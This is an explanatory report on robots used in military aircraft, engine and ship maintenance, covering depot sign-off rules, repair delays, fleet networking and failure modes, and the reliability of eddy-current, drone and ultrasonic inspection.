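# General-purpose robots in military maintenance and operations, and the security of connected robot fleets

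## The robots, the places they work and the networks that connect them

Military maintenance robots inspect, clean, coat or repair aircraft, engines, ships and vehicles. Armed forces already use purpose-built robots, each designed for one kind of job, such as scanning turbine disks for cracks. In 2026 they also began trials of general-purpose robots, which are meant to take on many jobs through new software or training and usually have arms, along with legs or wheels. A humanoid is a general-purpose robot shaped roughly like a person so that it can fit into people's existing workspaces and use their tools.

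Robots of either sort can work as a fleet, in which several machines take their jobs from the same software, send their data to the same server and receive new programs from the same supplier. This lets one person run many robots, which is a large part of a fleet's appeal. The same connections also let a single break-in, bad update or flawed control program affect every machine at once.

### Who does the work and who signs for it

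The flight line is where aircraft at an air base stand between flights while crews service, fuel and arm them. Jobs there are usually short, and crews must finish them before the next flight. In the United States, the Department of the Air Force's *Aircraft and Equipment Maintenance Management* (2026), the basic rulebook for maintenance at bases, provides for a production superintendent, a flightline expediter and quality-assurance inspectors. Under a supplement that the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued in February, a control room at the 445th Airlift Wing, a reserve unit, keeps in touch with the superintendent and the expediters about each aircraft's location, its condition and when it should be usable again.

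A depot is a large plant for overhauls. Air Force Materiel Command's *Depot Maintenance Principles* (2024) defines work as depot-level when it needs extensive industrial facilities, specialised tools or specially trained people that lower maintenance levels lack. The US Air Force has three depots with roughly 22,000 people in total, according to the Government Accountability Office audit *Air Force Readiness* (2026). Ogden, in Utah, handles fighters, all of the Air Force's landing gear and most of the other services'. Oklahoma City overhauls engines, tankers and bombers, and Warner Robins, in Georgia, handles large transports such as the C-5 and the C-130.

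Mechanics find some damage by eye as they open up an aircraft. Depots use nondestructive testers to look for the rest. According to GAO, these workers examine metals, composites and other materials for internal and external defects, corrosion and moisture. When damage falls outside the published repair instructions, the depot has to ask engineers for a decision before anyone can fix it.

Sign-off is the recorded decision of an authorised person that maintenance work is complete and the equipment may be used. In the depots, it starts when a certified employee marks the work control document with their own stamp, vouching that the work meets the technical requirements. Air Force Materiel Command requires a "second set of eyes" on critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause a catastrophic failure, endanger a flight or create an imminent hazard to people. Certification is specific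 to a person and a task, and it lapses automatically if required refresher training expires.

The sign-offs required on an aircraft's forms are a further barrier for robots. In U.S. Air Force records, a red X grounds the aircraft, and the depots keep a roster of the people who may clear one. In the U.S. Navy, the maintenance officer or a representative, usually the maintenance chief, may release an aircraft only after checking that every fault that grounded it has been signed off, according to the naval training text *Aircraft Status Reports*. People provide all of these signatures, though a robot can supply photographs and measurements to inform the decision. The depot rules allow only certified personnel to stamp the work.

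### Why the depots want help, and what robots would not fix

The usual argument for using robots is that maintenance runs late. GAO compared how many days the work on each Air Force aircraft took with the number planners had set before the aircraft arrived. It found that 31 percent of aircraft finished late in fiscal 2019 and 73 percent in fiscal 2024. An earlier GAO audit found that Navy depots finished only 45 to 63 percent of their aircraft on time from 2014 to 2019.

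The 73 percent figure measures delays against the original deadlines. Depots may ask for a later deadline when they discover unplanned work, even up to 15 days after finishing the job. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*, only 34 percent of aircraft were late against the revised dates in fiscal 2024. But the revised dates are a poor measure of delay. At Oklahoma City, 85 aircraft, or 64 percent, overran their original dates that year, yet the depot reported no delays because it moved each of their deadlines to match the time the work had taken. The magazine also described an F-15 that went into Warner Robins for a planned 151 days, stayed three years and was never counted as late.

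Even the original-date figure treats an overrun of a day like an overrun of a year. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, 46 percent of KC-46 tankers ran late, by a median of 8 days. Among C-5s it was 83 percent, by a median of 376 days. (GAO took these medians over the late aircraft only.)

Robots could reduce some of these delays, but probably not most of them. Air Force officials attribute much of the delay to unplanned work. Maintainers open an ageing aircraft, find unlisted corrosion or stress cracks, and then need extra parts, engineering approvals and labour. A robot might find the crack sooner, but the repair would still need parts and approval. Air Force records attribute some delays to having too many aircraft in work at once, which is a scheduling problem. The Air Force cannot say how much of the delay slow inspection causes, because its system for recording causes has no category for unplanned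 work and nobody at Materiel Command analyses the entries across the depots. GAO recommended changing both. The Air Force agreed to capture the missing data, though not in that system.

An executive of Asylon Robotics, which supplies inspection robots to Warner Robins, told South (2026, *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections*) that a full manual inspection can take four to six weeks, and that robots and software could cut this to hours or days. This is a company's claim about its own product, but even cutting inspection from six weeks to nothing would save only 42 days, about a ninth of the median C-5 overrun. The indirect saving could be larger, because finding a crack in the first week lets planners order parts that week. Maintenance could also take longer for a while if more thorough inspections find more damage to repair.

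All three depots have filled at least 90 percent of their posts since 2020, but they are short of people in certain trades, including inspection. Warner Robins had fewer than 90 percent of its authorised nondestructive testers in fiscal 2021, 2023 and 2024. Depot officials blame better pay in private firms, but GAO's comparison for 2024 found that median pay for nondestructive testers was higher in depots than in the private sector, although the auditors could not adjust for experience or match the tasks exactly. A federal hiring freeze then stopped recruitment in early 2025, and 619 employees left the depots under a government resignation scheme. A robot that takes thousands of photographs may ease the shortage of inspectors or add to it, because somebody qualified still has to judge what the photographs show.

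### Kinds of robot and kinds of control

Military interest in maintenance robots predates the current humanoids. In December 2019 the ARM Institute, a public-private robotics consortium with Pentagon funding, invited its members to propose projects for military maintenance (The Robot Report, *Robotics in Sustainment project call issued by ARM for automated military maintenance*, 2019). The preliminary topics included autonomous coating, automated reclamation and a snake robot built to withstand its environment. Most of these would suit a single-purpose machine.

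A robot built for one task is still easier to trust than a general-purpose one. Engineers who build a robot to scan one family of parts can hold the part in place, limit the robot's movements and test it on samples with known flaws, but the robot may be useless when the work changes. In principle, a general-purpose robot can carry a camera in the morning and open panels in the afternoon, without anyone rebuilding the hangar around it. But success at one job is weak evidence that it will succeed at another, so each new job needs its own tests. Some of these robots use a learned control model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Programmers don't write out those movements line by line, and engineers find out what the model does largely by trying it.

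Robots built for the same purpose can differ in how much a person controls them. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance, as in remote-controlled aircraft towing, for which the U.S. Air Force (2023) added a special operator certification at its training command. Under supervised autonomy, the robot's own software carries out the task while a person watches and can step in. Under unsupervised autonomy, a person sees only the result. One robot can work in all three modes during a single shift, so "autonomous" describes a task better than it describes a machine.

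### One order through a bay of five robots

The connections are easier to follow in an example. The depot bay below is invented and describes no real site.

Two drones photograph the tops of the wings, fuselage and tail of a transport aircraft in the bay. Two four-legged robots walk underneath and use cameras to inspect the belly and wheel wells. One humanoid robot opens light access panels and holds a sensor against the aircraft's skin. One operator at a console can pause any or all of the robots but has no authority to sign off maintenance. One server in the next room runs the fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs to the robots, collects their data and shows their state to the operator. The server is linked to the supplier's cloud (computers the supplier runs elsewhere) and to the depot's maintenance records.

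Warner Robins is assembling a similar mix. Drones and four-legged robots already photograph aircraft there, and a contract announced in December 2026 will add a humanoid called Digit. Asylon hopes that one operator will control at least five robots at the site, according to UA.News' *Siły Powietrzne USA wykorzystają humanoidalnego robota do inspekcji samolotów wojskowych*, a Polish-language summary of a report by the aviation site AeroTime. That ratio more or less rules out teleoperation as the normal way to work. It also weakens supervision, because if the humanoid jams a panel and the operator takes over its arms, the others keep working unsupervised.

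For example, an order to inspect the top of the left wing for corrosion and damaged fasteners begins in the maintenance information system, the database where the depots must document their work. The operator transfers the order to the fleet manager, which chooses the drone with the fuller battery, loads a flight path for that type of aircraft and keeps the other drone out of the way.

The server then sends the path over the bay's local radio network. Radio is difficult to use in hangars because a large metal aircraft blocks and reflects signals. South reports that the companies test radio coverage on their monthly visits to Warner Robins, along with battery endurance and flight corridors.

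An onboard computer keeps the drone level by correcting the motors many times a second. These corrections cannot wait for a reply from a server, so they have to be computed on the drone. Other software compares the camera images with the planned path and steers around obstacles. If the radio link drops, the drone hovers, lands or flies back to its starting point, depending on its programming.

During the flight the drone sends telemetry (automatic data about its position, condition and surroundings). It then sends its photographs, and image-analysis software marks the suspect spots. In this bay that software runs in the supplier's cloud. Engineers also use the cloud to diagnose faults and prepare over-the-air updates, which are new software sent to the robots through the network. Pictures of a military aircraft therefore leave the building, and software that can change how all five robots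 move comes in by the same route.

Finally, the findings go into the maintenance records. A human inspector looks at the marked spots, sends a nondestructive tester to two of them and orders a repair. A mechanic does the repair and stamps it, and a second person checks it if the task is critical. The Oklahoma City Air Logistics Complex's *Depot Maintenance Principles* require its staff to keep overhaul records for at least seven years, so a mistake that reaches them can stay there for years.

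Even a few missing photographs can lead an inspector to accept a strip of wing that nobody has looked at. This could happen if the flight path calls for 400 photographs, only 388 arrive, and the screen shows "no defects found" without mentioning the missing 12.

### Three ways of going wrong

Those 12 photographs could be missing because of a compromise, meaning that someone has taken control of a robot or the server, or is stealing data. An intruder might have deleted the photographs to hide damage. An intruder might also copy all 400 photographs without disturbing the inspection, and the operator would see nothing wrong.

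They could be missing because of a malfunction in a part or a program, such as a loose camera cable or a crash while the software was saving a file. Maintenance crews know this kind of trouble well, and they can often find something broken.

The last possibility is unexpected behaviour, where the system does something nobody intended even though it works as built and a technician would find no fault in it. Suppose the programmers programmed the drone to stay three metres from any obstacle and to mark the job complete when it reached the end of its path. If someone has left a work stand beside the wing, the drone steers around the stand, never photographs the strip behind it, and still reports the job complete.

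A programming error that makes software depart from its specification counts as a malfunction. If an intruder uses the same error to take control, the event counts as a compromise. If the specification itself leads to the bad result, as with the work stand, the event counts as unexpected behaviour.

The operator sees the same thing on the console in each case, but the right response differs. Replacing the camera cable fixes a loose connection but doesn't remove an intruder. Restarting the server might clear a crash but also erase the traces of a break-in. In the work stand case, the urgent task is to find every earlier inspection that ran under the same instructions, perhaps on other aircraft, because the drones may have skipped strips there too.

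When the cause of a problem is unknown, depots already impound the aircraft or equipment, isolating it and its records until an investigation is complete. Air Force Materiel Command requires this after evidence of tampering or sabotage and after certain listed failures, and it lets the responsible official impound equipment over any "serious anomaly". Most of the listed failures involve aircraft, such as an engine flaming out or a control surface moving without a command. The procedure is harder to apply to a robot fleet. If one drone in the five-robot bay behaves unexpectedly, the equipment investigators most need to isolate may be the server, and isolating it could also halt the other four robots.

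## Robots that inspect and repair engines

In an engine overhaul, mechanics remove the engine from the aircraft, take it apart and clean the parts. Inspectors then look for cracks, wear and corrosion. The shop repairs or replaces any parts that fail inspection, gathers a complete set, reassembles the engine and tests it on a stand.

Robots already do some of the inspection, parts supply and reassembly, but are harder to find at the other steps. Aviation Week's *Pratt Speeds GTF AOG Recovery Through Robotic Innovations* describes a Singapore overhaul shop owned jointly by the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and SIA Engineering. Robots there photograph arriving engines, inspect disks and assemble modules, but the article mentions none that remove engines, clean parts or run tests. The shop works on airliner engines. For military engines, the robots with a long public record are the crack-finding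 machines at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, home of the Oklahoma City depot.

### Finding cracks with a coil

The Tinker machines inspect disks, the heavy wheels that hold an engine's blades and spin with them. A disk that bursts can throw pieces through the engine casing, so the Air Force wants to find cracks while they are still too small to see.

Eddy-current inspection finds cracks with a small coil that carries alternating current close to the metal. The coil's changing magnetic field induces circular currents, called eddy currents, near the surface. A crack blocks some of these currents, which changes the coil's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), and the instrument records the change. The method doesn't suit every part. *Decision-level multi-method fusion of spatially scattered data from nondestructive inspection* (2015) compared inspection techniques on a magnetic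 metal ring and found that magnetic-field sensors did far better than eddy currents.

Eddy currents weaken with depth. The engineering research organisation TWI defines the standard depth of penetration as the depth at which they have fallen to 37 percent of their strength at the surface. The formula is:

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here δ is the depth, ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency of the current and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability, a measure of how readily it becomes magnetised.

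Ti-6Al-4V is a common titanium alloy. The Air Force technical order *T.O. 33B-1-1* lists its conductivity as 1 percent of the copper standard, which makes its resistivity about 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ ohm-metres. The alloy is not magnetic, so μ is 4π × 10⁻⁷ in SI units. At 2 MHz, the depth is a little over 0.46 mm, and the shortcut formula in the military standard *MIL-STD-1537C* gives nearly the same answer. Cutting the frequency to a quarter doubles the depth. In copper, which conducts a hundred times better, the depth at 2 MHz would be only about 0.05 mm.

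The signal also changes if the gap between the probe and the metal changes, an effect known as lift-off. If the inspector's hand drifts, it can produce a false signal or hide a real one. A robot helps most here because it can hold the probe at the same distance and move it at the same speed for hours.

Mobility Engineering Technology's 2006 article *Eddy Current Inspection System* describes the Tinker station. A technician clamps a disk to a turntable. A mechanical arm, which rides on a granite block for stability, then moves a probe over, around and through the turning disk. The station uses different probes for different features, such as the dovetail slots that grip the blades. On one type of high-pressure turbine disk, a new scanning pattern cut the inspection time for those slots by 65 percent.

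The machines came out of a 1980s Air Force programme called Retirement for Cause. Until then, the Air Force had replaced every disk after a fixed number of operating hours, even if it was sound. The new inspections allowed it to keep each disk in use until it found a reason to retire it. Disks cost from $25,000 to several hundred thousand dollars each. *Eddy Current Inspection Shop saves lives, money* (Heusel, 2005) reports estimated savings of $4.7 million a year from extending the life of parts by at least 4,000 hours. At that rate, the Air Force would need about 17 years to recover the more than $80 million it had invested in the system, although this leaves out the value of any accidents prevented.

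These robots are in service on military engines. In 2005 the shop could inspect parts from six engine families, including the F100 and F110 fighter engines. In November 2025 the Air Force awarded KBR Wyle Services a $12.8 million contract for eddy-current inspection services at Tinker (SAM Daily, *Eddy Current Inspection Services*, 2025). The Air Force held no competition, stating that only one responsible supplier could do the work. According to Starbridge, a procurement-data company, KBR Wyle will maintain the hardware and software and perform mandated engine inspections for one year, with four optional extensions. An earlier contract also covered network equipment and data storage (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, *Wyle wins US Air Force contract*, 2013).

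### How reliable is an inspection?

Heusel reported that the Tinker shop could detect flaws as small as five thousandths of an inch, or about 0.13 mm. (He also said these flaws were thousands of times smaller than those older methods could find, but by his own figures they are 70 times smaller.) The smallest flaw an inspection can find is a poor guide to safety, because the inspection may find one flaw of that size and miss the next ten. The Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) tells testers to look for the largest crack the system can miss.

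Engineers express this as a probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. The flaw size that the inspection finds 90 percent of the time is called a90. Testers can only estimate a90 because they have a limited number of cracked samples, so they use a more cautious figure, a90/95, calculated so that it would exceed the true a90 in 95 out of 100 similar experiments.

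AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate damage, describes two ways to run such a test, one of which uses many cracks of a single size. If an inspection had only a 90 percent chance of finding each crack, its chance of finding 29 out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 percent. Finding all 29 therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the inspection detects cracks of that size at least 90 percent of the time. If it misses one, it has to find 45 out of 46 to show the same thing.

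The other way is to test cracks of many sizes and fit a curve to the results. The Department of Defense recommends using at least 40 cracked sites for this if the instrument measures signal strength, and at least 60 if it records only a hit or a miss. Testers should pick inspectors and probes at random from those the shop will use, since testing only the best inspector shows little about the others. The samples should have the same shape and surface finish as real parts, and the test should use the software version planned for production.

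Older figures for flaw detection may be unreliable. In 2022 NASA began retracing where the flaw sizes in its inspection standard came from, and some rested on tests from the 1970s. According to a paper published by ICAF, an international committee on aircraft fatigue, most of the sizes did not correspond to the 90 percent detection rate that NASA had claimed. The early methods had produced sizes that were too optimistic by modern analysis.

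The false-call rate, the share of sound places flagged as cracked, belongs beside a90/95, but companies often leave it out. An inspector can nearly always find smaller cracks by lowering the signal threshold for a detection, but more scratches and electrical noise will then count as cracks. An older test for the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, gave both numbers. On riveted aircraft skins, some eddy-current systems reliably found cracks of 0.040 inch (1 mm) with a false-call rate below 1 percent.

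Even a 1 percent false-call rate can be expensive when a disk has many slots. Suppose a disk has 50 sound slots, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false call. The chance that the disk passes is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so the shop would wrongly flag about 39 of every 100 good disks. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it would flag about 5. The Department of Defense asks for tests on at least 1,000 crack-free sites to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

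### What a missed crack does to the schedule

According to AFGROW, engineers commonly treat a90 or a90/95 as the crack size an inspection reliably finds. They can then assume a crack just below that size remains in the part and calculate how long it would take to become dangerous.

For example, suppose a disk will break when a crack reaches 8 mm, cracks in it double in length every 2,000 flying hours, and the inspection's a90/95 is 0.5 mm. These numbers are invented, and real cracks grow at rates that depend on load, temperature and material. A 0.5 mm crack takes four doublings, or 8,000 hours, to reach 8 mm. The engineers halve this and inspect every 4,000 hours, so that a crack missed once will be inspected again before the disk breaks.

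The first inspection has about a 10 percent chance of missing the 0.5 mm crack. If it misses, the crack will be 2 mm long at the next inspection and the disk will have 4,000 hours left. If the chance of missing a 2 mm crack is 1 percent, the chance of missing the crack both times is about 10 percent of 1 percent, or one in a thousand.

But that multiplication is valid only if the two misses have unrelated causes. If the robot's path never crosses the corner where the crack starts, the robot will miss the crack again at 4,000 hours, and the disk will break. It would also miss that corner on every other disk inspected with the same program. The Department of Defense lists "repeated inspections improve detection" as a common misconception, because looking again with the same system isn't an independent check. The second inspection is still worth doing, since a crack that has grown in the meantime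 is easier to find. A different method, such as ultrasound, would better guard against a shared cause.

The interval is also too long if the missed crack is much larger. A 2.5 mm crack in this disk would reach 8 mm in about 3,360 hours, some 640 hours before the next inspection. Such a miss should be very rare, but the next inspection would come too late, so the handbook emphasizes the largest crack that an inspection can miss.

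### Cameras and crawlers

Eddy currents are good for finding cracks, but inspectors also have to look for dents, scratches and corrosion. They do this by eye with a flashlight and a mirror, often for eight to twelve hours a day.

GE Aerospace uses what it calls white-light robots for part of this work, and first deployed them in autumn 2024 at one of its service centres. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026), an article on GE's website, describes two industrial arms that move optical scanners over the whole surface of a turbine disk. Software assigns a number to each dent, crack or patch of corrosion and stores the record in the cloud under the part's serial number. An inspector can start the scan, do another job and come back to judge the images on a screen.

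The white-light robots are in service, but the disk Norris describes comes from the GE90, an airliner engine, and he names no military engine. He also gives no probability of detection or false-call rate. A sharper, more consistent picture should help an inspector, but GE would have to measure how much.

Mechanics must take an engine apart to reach its disks. To look inside an assembled engine, inspectors use a borescope, a camera on a thin tube or cable that they feed in through small openings. The name "automated borescope" can be misleading, because the software usually automates the guidance or the analysis while a person still moves the camera. In April 2026 GE Aerospace (2026) and Waygate Technologies announced inspection templates for the GEnx, another airliner engine. The borescope's screen shows the inspector which view of each turbine blade to capture, and the software labels the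 images. Customers can already use the templates.

Pratt & Whitney has concentrated on analysing borescope video. In July 2026 its parent company RTX (2026) announced the purchase of Aiir Innovations, an Amsterdam company whose software picks out possible damage in the footage. Commercial customers and maintenance shops already use the software.

Snake-arm robots bend at many joints and are meant to reach places that a straight tool can't. In the nearest military example, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the British firm OC Robotics built an arm that carries an eddy-current probe into an aircraft's wing while an operator steers it with a joystick. Maintainers usually have to take the wings off to check the surfaces it inspects, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Robotic Arm Streamlines Aircraft Maintenance*. This was a demonstration, and success in a wing is little evidence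 that the arm would fit through an engine's inspection ports.

GE's Sensiworm is meant to get further into an engine than a snake arm or an ordinary borescope, whose tip sags when unsupported. It is a soft robot a few inches long that crawls like an inchworm, with a camera and an electronic skin that senses the surface beneath it. The robot could enter through the turbine's inlet or exhaust and inspect areas missed by tools inserted through the usual ports, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GE Aerospace's 'Sensiworm' to aid inspections without engine disassembly*. In laboratory demonstrations, Sensiworm moved over engine parts and measured the thickness of their heat-resistant coatings.

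GE's worm robot was a prototype when the company presented it in 2023. The US Army Research Lab funds the partnership that supported it, but this doesn't show that the Army uses the robot or that anyone has tried it in a military engine. Its developer, Deepak Trivedi, told Norris (2023), in *Inside Job*, that a worm stuck or broken inside an engine would pose little risk when the engine starts, because it has no hard parts. A maintenance chief would probably want that tested before allowing the robot to be used in a fighter's engine.

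### Repair, parts and reassembly

Trivedi also imagines a Sensiworm that finds a bare patch in a coating and deposits new material on it. This is still a proposal, and robotic repair of engines is much less advanced than robotic inspection. In 2025, Pratt & Whitney introduced an additive repair process for its GTF airliner engines, which builds up material on worn parts. The company claims to have cut process time by more than 60 percent, according to Assembly Magazine. But the process is done on a workbench, which is still far from a robot repairing an engine on its own.

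Robots already help supply parts for military engines. At an automated store in Oklahoma City, near Tinker Air Force Base, Pratt & Whitney uses robotic carts to collect bins of parts. Workers there assemble kits for Air Force mechanics who maintain the F135 (the F-35's engine), the F119 (the F-22's) and the F117 (the C-17's). The site's head told RTX that finding a replacement part might once have taken two days and now takes two hours. This is the company's own figure, and it covers only the search, not the wait for the factory to make a part the store doesn't have.

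Reassembly robots have made the most progress on airliner engines. RTX's *A day in the life of Alfred* (2024) describes a robot in Singapore that puts rotors in an oven, waits for them to cool and moves them to a hydraulic machine that stacks them in line. Pratt & Whitney told Aviation Week that Alfred had halved the process time, cut labour by 87.5 percent and completed more than 200 modules, all of which had passed. By the same calculation as for the test with 29 cracks, 200 passes out of 200 are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.5 percent.

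The same shop's automated system for inspecting compressor disks cut inspection time by 54 percent. A person still has to verify each result, and the shop is discussing with regulators whether they might accept the robot's analysis.

Tests on unrealistic parts can mislead, as they did with BARB, a newer assembly robot at Pratt & Whitney's plant in Middletown, Connecticut. BARB puts together bearings for the PW1100G, a GTF engine that the Singapore shop also overhauls. It heats one part and cools another so that they fit, presses them together and checks the dimensions. TWZ's *Meet BARB, The Robot That’s A Glimpse At Future Jet Engine Assembly* reports that engineers first tried it on scrap parts, which were old and dull. When they switched to new parts, the vision system struggled with the shiny metal. The Department of Defense warns about this mistake when it asks for test samples with a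 realistic surface finish. The robot arrived in late 2024, and the company needed until early 2026 to get it through a whole cycle repeatedly without help.

BARB has since cut hands-on time by 80 percent, according to the company. Adapting the idea to fighter engines will be harder. Workers build the F135 upright in pits in the floor, so a robot has trouble reaching parts of it, and fastening nuts and bolts still takes more dexterity than the company's robots have. Executives told TWZ that military customers were very interested, but no executive described a working robot on the F135 line.

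### Trials on military engines

Few public trials of robots or new inspection software on military engines date from 2025 or 2026. The clearest one in the United States is Pratt & Whitney's trial of the Aiir borescope software on the F135. RTX announced that it had completed this pilot. McDonald (2026), in *Pratt & Whitney acquires Aiir Innovations to bolster AI-assisted borescope inspections*, reported that the head of Pratt & Whitney's military engine business said her division was prototyping the technology. Neither account describes routine use. The software helps a human inspector, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a robot could do the inspection.

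Military engines may get inspection robots later than airline engines do. John Sneden, who runs engine programmes for the US Air Force, made a similar point about software that predicts maintenance needs. In *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* (McDonald, 2026), he says these tools typically appear where the Air Force flies a commercial style of engine and can benefit from what airlines already use. If inspection robots follow the same path, they will probably reach the engines of tankers and transports before those of most fighters.

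There is even less public information about military use in Europe and Asia. Aiir is a European company and the Singapore shop is a leading site for engine robots, but their public results come from commercial engines. Armed forces in these regions may be running trials without announcing them.

RTX promotes the F135 software as getting more accurate over time by adapting to inspectors' feedback, which raises a problem that the Tinker machines mostly avoid. Under the Department of Defense's handbook, once testers have measured a system's probability of detection, the shop should not change the process without another test to show the effect. An update could improve detection on average and still make one kind of crack easier to miss. If inspectors keep dismissing a faint mark that later turns out to matter, the software could learn to ignore it too. RTX's announcement gives no detection or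 false-call rates for any version of the software.

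## Robots that inspect and repair aircraft, ships and parts

A shop can clamp a turbine disk to a turntable and rotate it under the robot's probe. Aircraft and ships are too large for that, so the robot has to move around them and keep track of which areas it has covered. Robots that treat surfaces or make parts pose a different risk because they change the metal, and a mistake can ruin it.

### Photographing an aircraft at Warner Robins

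The drones and four-legged robots at Warner Robins are part of a trial called MARIA (Multi-modal Autonomous Robotics for Inspection of Aircraft). The depot picked Asylon's system after a 2025 showcase with six finalists, and depot and Asylon staff ran a first test flight in April 2026. Asylon announced the contract in July. SBCC, a firm that worked on the project, reports in *Innovative Small Business Asylon Robotics Advances Air Force Aircraft Inspection Modernization* (2026) that the contract is worth $2.34 million.

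MARIA is for general visual inspections. These are usually defined as searches for obvious damage, made from within touching distance and in ordinary light (Mighty, 2023, *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections*, citing an industry standard). At Warner Robins, inspectors sometimes have to wear a harness to get close enough (Kovac, 2026, *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes*).

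The robots' shapes suggest the same split as in the invented five-robot bay, though Asylon's announcement doesn't list which surfaces each one covers. The drone would photograph the top of the aircraft, where a person would need a harness or a lift, and the four-legged robot would photograph the belly, where a drone has little room to fly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the four-legged robot is a Boston Dynamics Spot with added equipment. Its battery lasts about 90 minutes.

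The robots send back photographs, telemetry and lidar scans. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and thousands of these measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surface. Asylon's DroneIQ software shows the results as flat images or on a 3D model of the aircraft, according to *Asylon Awarded Phase III U.S. Air Force Aircraft Inspection Contract* (Crowley, 2026). Mechanics can judge a patch of corrosion better from a photograph, but the model helps them find it on a fuselage covered in identical rivets.

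A camera that inspects an aircraft from a distance needs high resolution to show small defects. If a photograph 8,000 pixels wide covers two metres of the aircraft's skin, each pixel covers 0.25 mm, so a scratch 1 mm wide spans four pixels. From twice as far away, the same scratch spans only two pixels, and an inspector could easily mistake it for dirt.

People decide what counts as damage. Crowley describes the inspections as "unattended", while the depot's technical director told Kovac that "there's always a human in the loop". Both can be true if the robots take the pictures by themselves and maintainers judge them afterwards. When certified inspectors at the base find a flaw, structural engineers work out the repair, according to *Aircraft integrity*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

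The system isn't yet in routine use. Asylon told South that robotic inspections began in early 2026, but in December a depot official said maintainers had mostly watched the robots and worked with them during company visits. By then the base had spent about $2.35 million on one robot dog and one drone. Officials expect to spend $10 million in total on three dogs and four drones, and to have the programme fully running in late summer 2027. They also expect photographing an aircraft's exterior to take hours instead of days. Asylon's announcement includes no figures for flaws found or missed.

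### What a drone found and missed

Mighty's thesis compares manual and drone inspection in a test on two aircraft at Boeing. One inspector examined each aircraft by hand and another worked only from a drone's photographs. Together, the two inspections found 23 different defects on the first aircraft, of which the photographs revealed 21 and the manual inspection 13. On the second aircraft they found 19, of which the photographs revealed 10 and the manual inspection 16.

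The extra finds on the first aircraft were on the tail fin and the top of the fuselage, which are hard to reach even with a lift. The second aircraft was dirty, and an inspector at a screen can't rub a mark to see if it comes off. The inspectors also had little training with the new method. They found it hard to tell from the photographs whether fasteners and covers were missing or wrongly fitted.

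Mighty reports a 68 percent saving in labour on the second aircraft, where the drone method missed nearly half the defects. Two people spent 2.73 hours each flying the drone, and one inspector spent 2.15 hours on 335 photographs, about 23 seconds each. The total was 7.61 hours of labour, against 23.94 for the manual inspection. Nobody timed the manual inspection, so Mighty used the standard hours printed on the task cards. The saving in elapsed time was smaller, at 47 percent. The drone method took 4.88 hours, and a crew working through the cards one after another would have needed 9.18.

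Software that marked likely defects didn't clearly help. Mighty gave two more inspectors the first aircraft's photographs with the software's marks on them. The software had raised eight false alarms, often over dirt or a change in paint colour, and missed seven defects. One inspector rejected three of the false alarms and the other rejected one. Of the seven missed defects, one inspector found two and the other found three. Mighty concluded that they tended to trust the software when unsure. Two inspectors are far too few to measure this effect, but it is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes.

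An executive at Near Earth, a drone inspection company, said in Aviation Week's *Drone Inspection Provider Eyes Commercial, Defense MRO Applications* that she would not trust a completely automated process until artificial intelligence could find every defect in changing light and shadow. Boeing and a Near Earth company have since used drone inspection on military aircraft, and *Autonomous Inspection* (Ransick, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a drone and damage-detection software on C-17 transports in Hawaii.

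### Measuring a ship's steel with sound

Cameras and lasers can't see corrosion on the far side of a steel plate. For that, inspectors use an ultrasonic gauge, which sends a pulse of sound into the plate and times the echo from the far face. The sound crosses the plate twice, so the thickness is:

d = v × t / 2

Here d is the thickness, v is the speed of sound in the metal and t is the time until the echo returns. Sound travels through steel at about 5,900 metres a second. If the echo takes 3.4 microseconds, the plate is 5,900 × 0.0000034 / 2 metres thick, or about 10 mm. If it was 12 mm thick when new, corrosion has removed a sixth of it.

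Paint can distort this measurement. If the plate has a 1 mm coating through which sound travels at 2,500 metres a second, the round trip through the coating adds 0.8 microseconds. A gauge that assumes the sound travelled only through steel would overstate the thickness by about 2.4 mm, making the corroded plate appear thicker than a new one. The gauge can avoid this error by timing the interval between repeated echoes from the far face, because the sound crosses only steel in that interval.

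Gecko Robotics, a Pittsburgh company, uses wall-climbing robots that carry ultrasonic sensors. In March 2026 the US Navy and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, gave it a five-year contract with a ceiling of $71 million. The government can order work up to that ceiling but doesn't have to. The first award is worth up to $54 million and covers 18 ships in the Pacific Fleet, including destroyers, according to Gecko Robotics (2026). That is up to $3 million a ship on average. In October the government raised the ceiling to $300 million.

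A robot's main advantage may be that it takes more readings. Suppose corrosion has eaten a round pit 20 mm across into the far side of a plate. An inspector who takes point readings on a 100 mm grid has about a 3 percent chance of hitting the pit. A robot that takes a reading every 10 mm in both directions will always hit it.

Gecko's chief technology officer told Cushman, in *Gecko Robotics brings robotic inspection technology to US Pacific Fleet*, that the robots can also scan a ship earlier, while it is still at the pier. Crews traditionally collect the data in dry dock, over weeks or months, and discover unplanned repairs, known as "growth work". Finding those repairs at the pier gives the yard time to order steel and assign welders.

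Flight decks are harder to inspect because of their thick non-skid coating. Gecko says its Komodo system can scan through this coating without stripping it and map corrosion across the whole deck. The company's press release, published in Seapower's *Gecko Robotics’ Contract More than Quadruples to $300 Million* (2026), calls the technology proprietary and doesn't explain how it distinguishes the coating from the steel.

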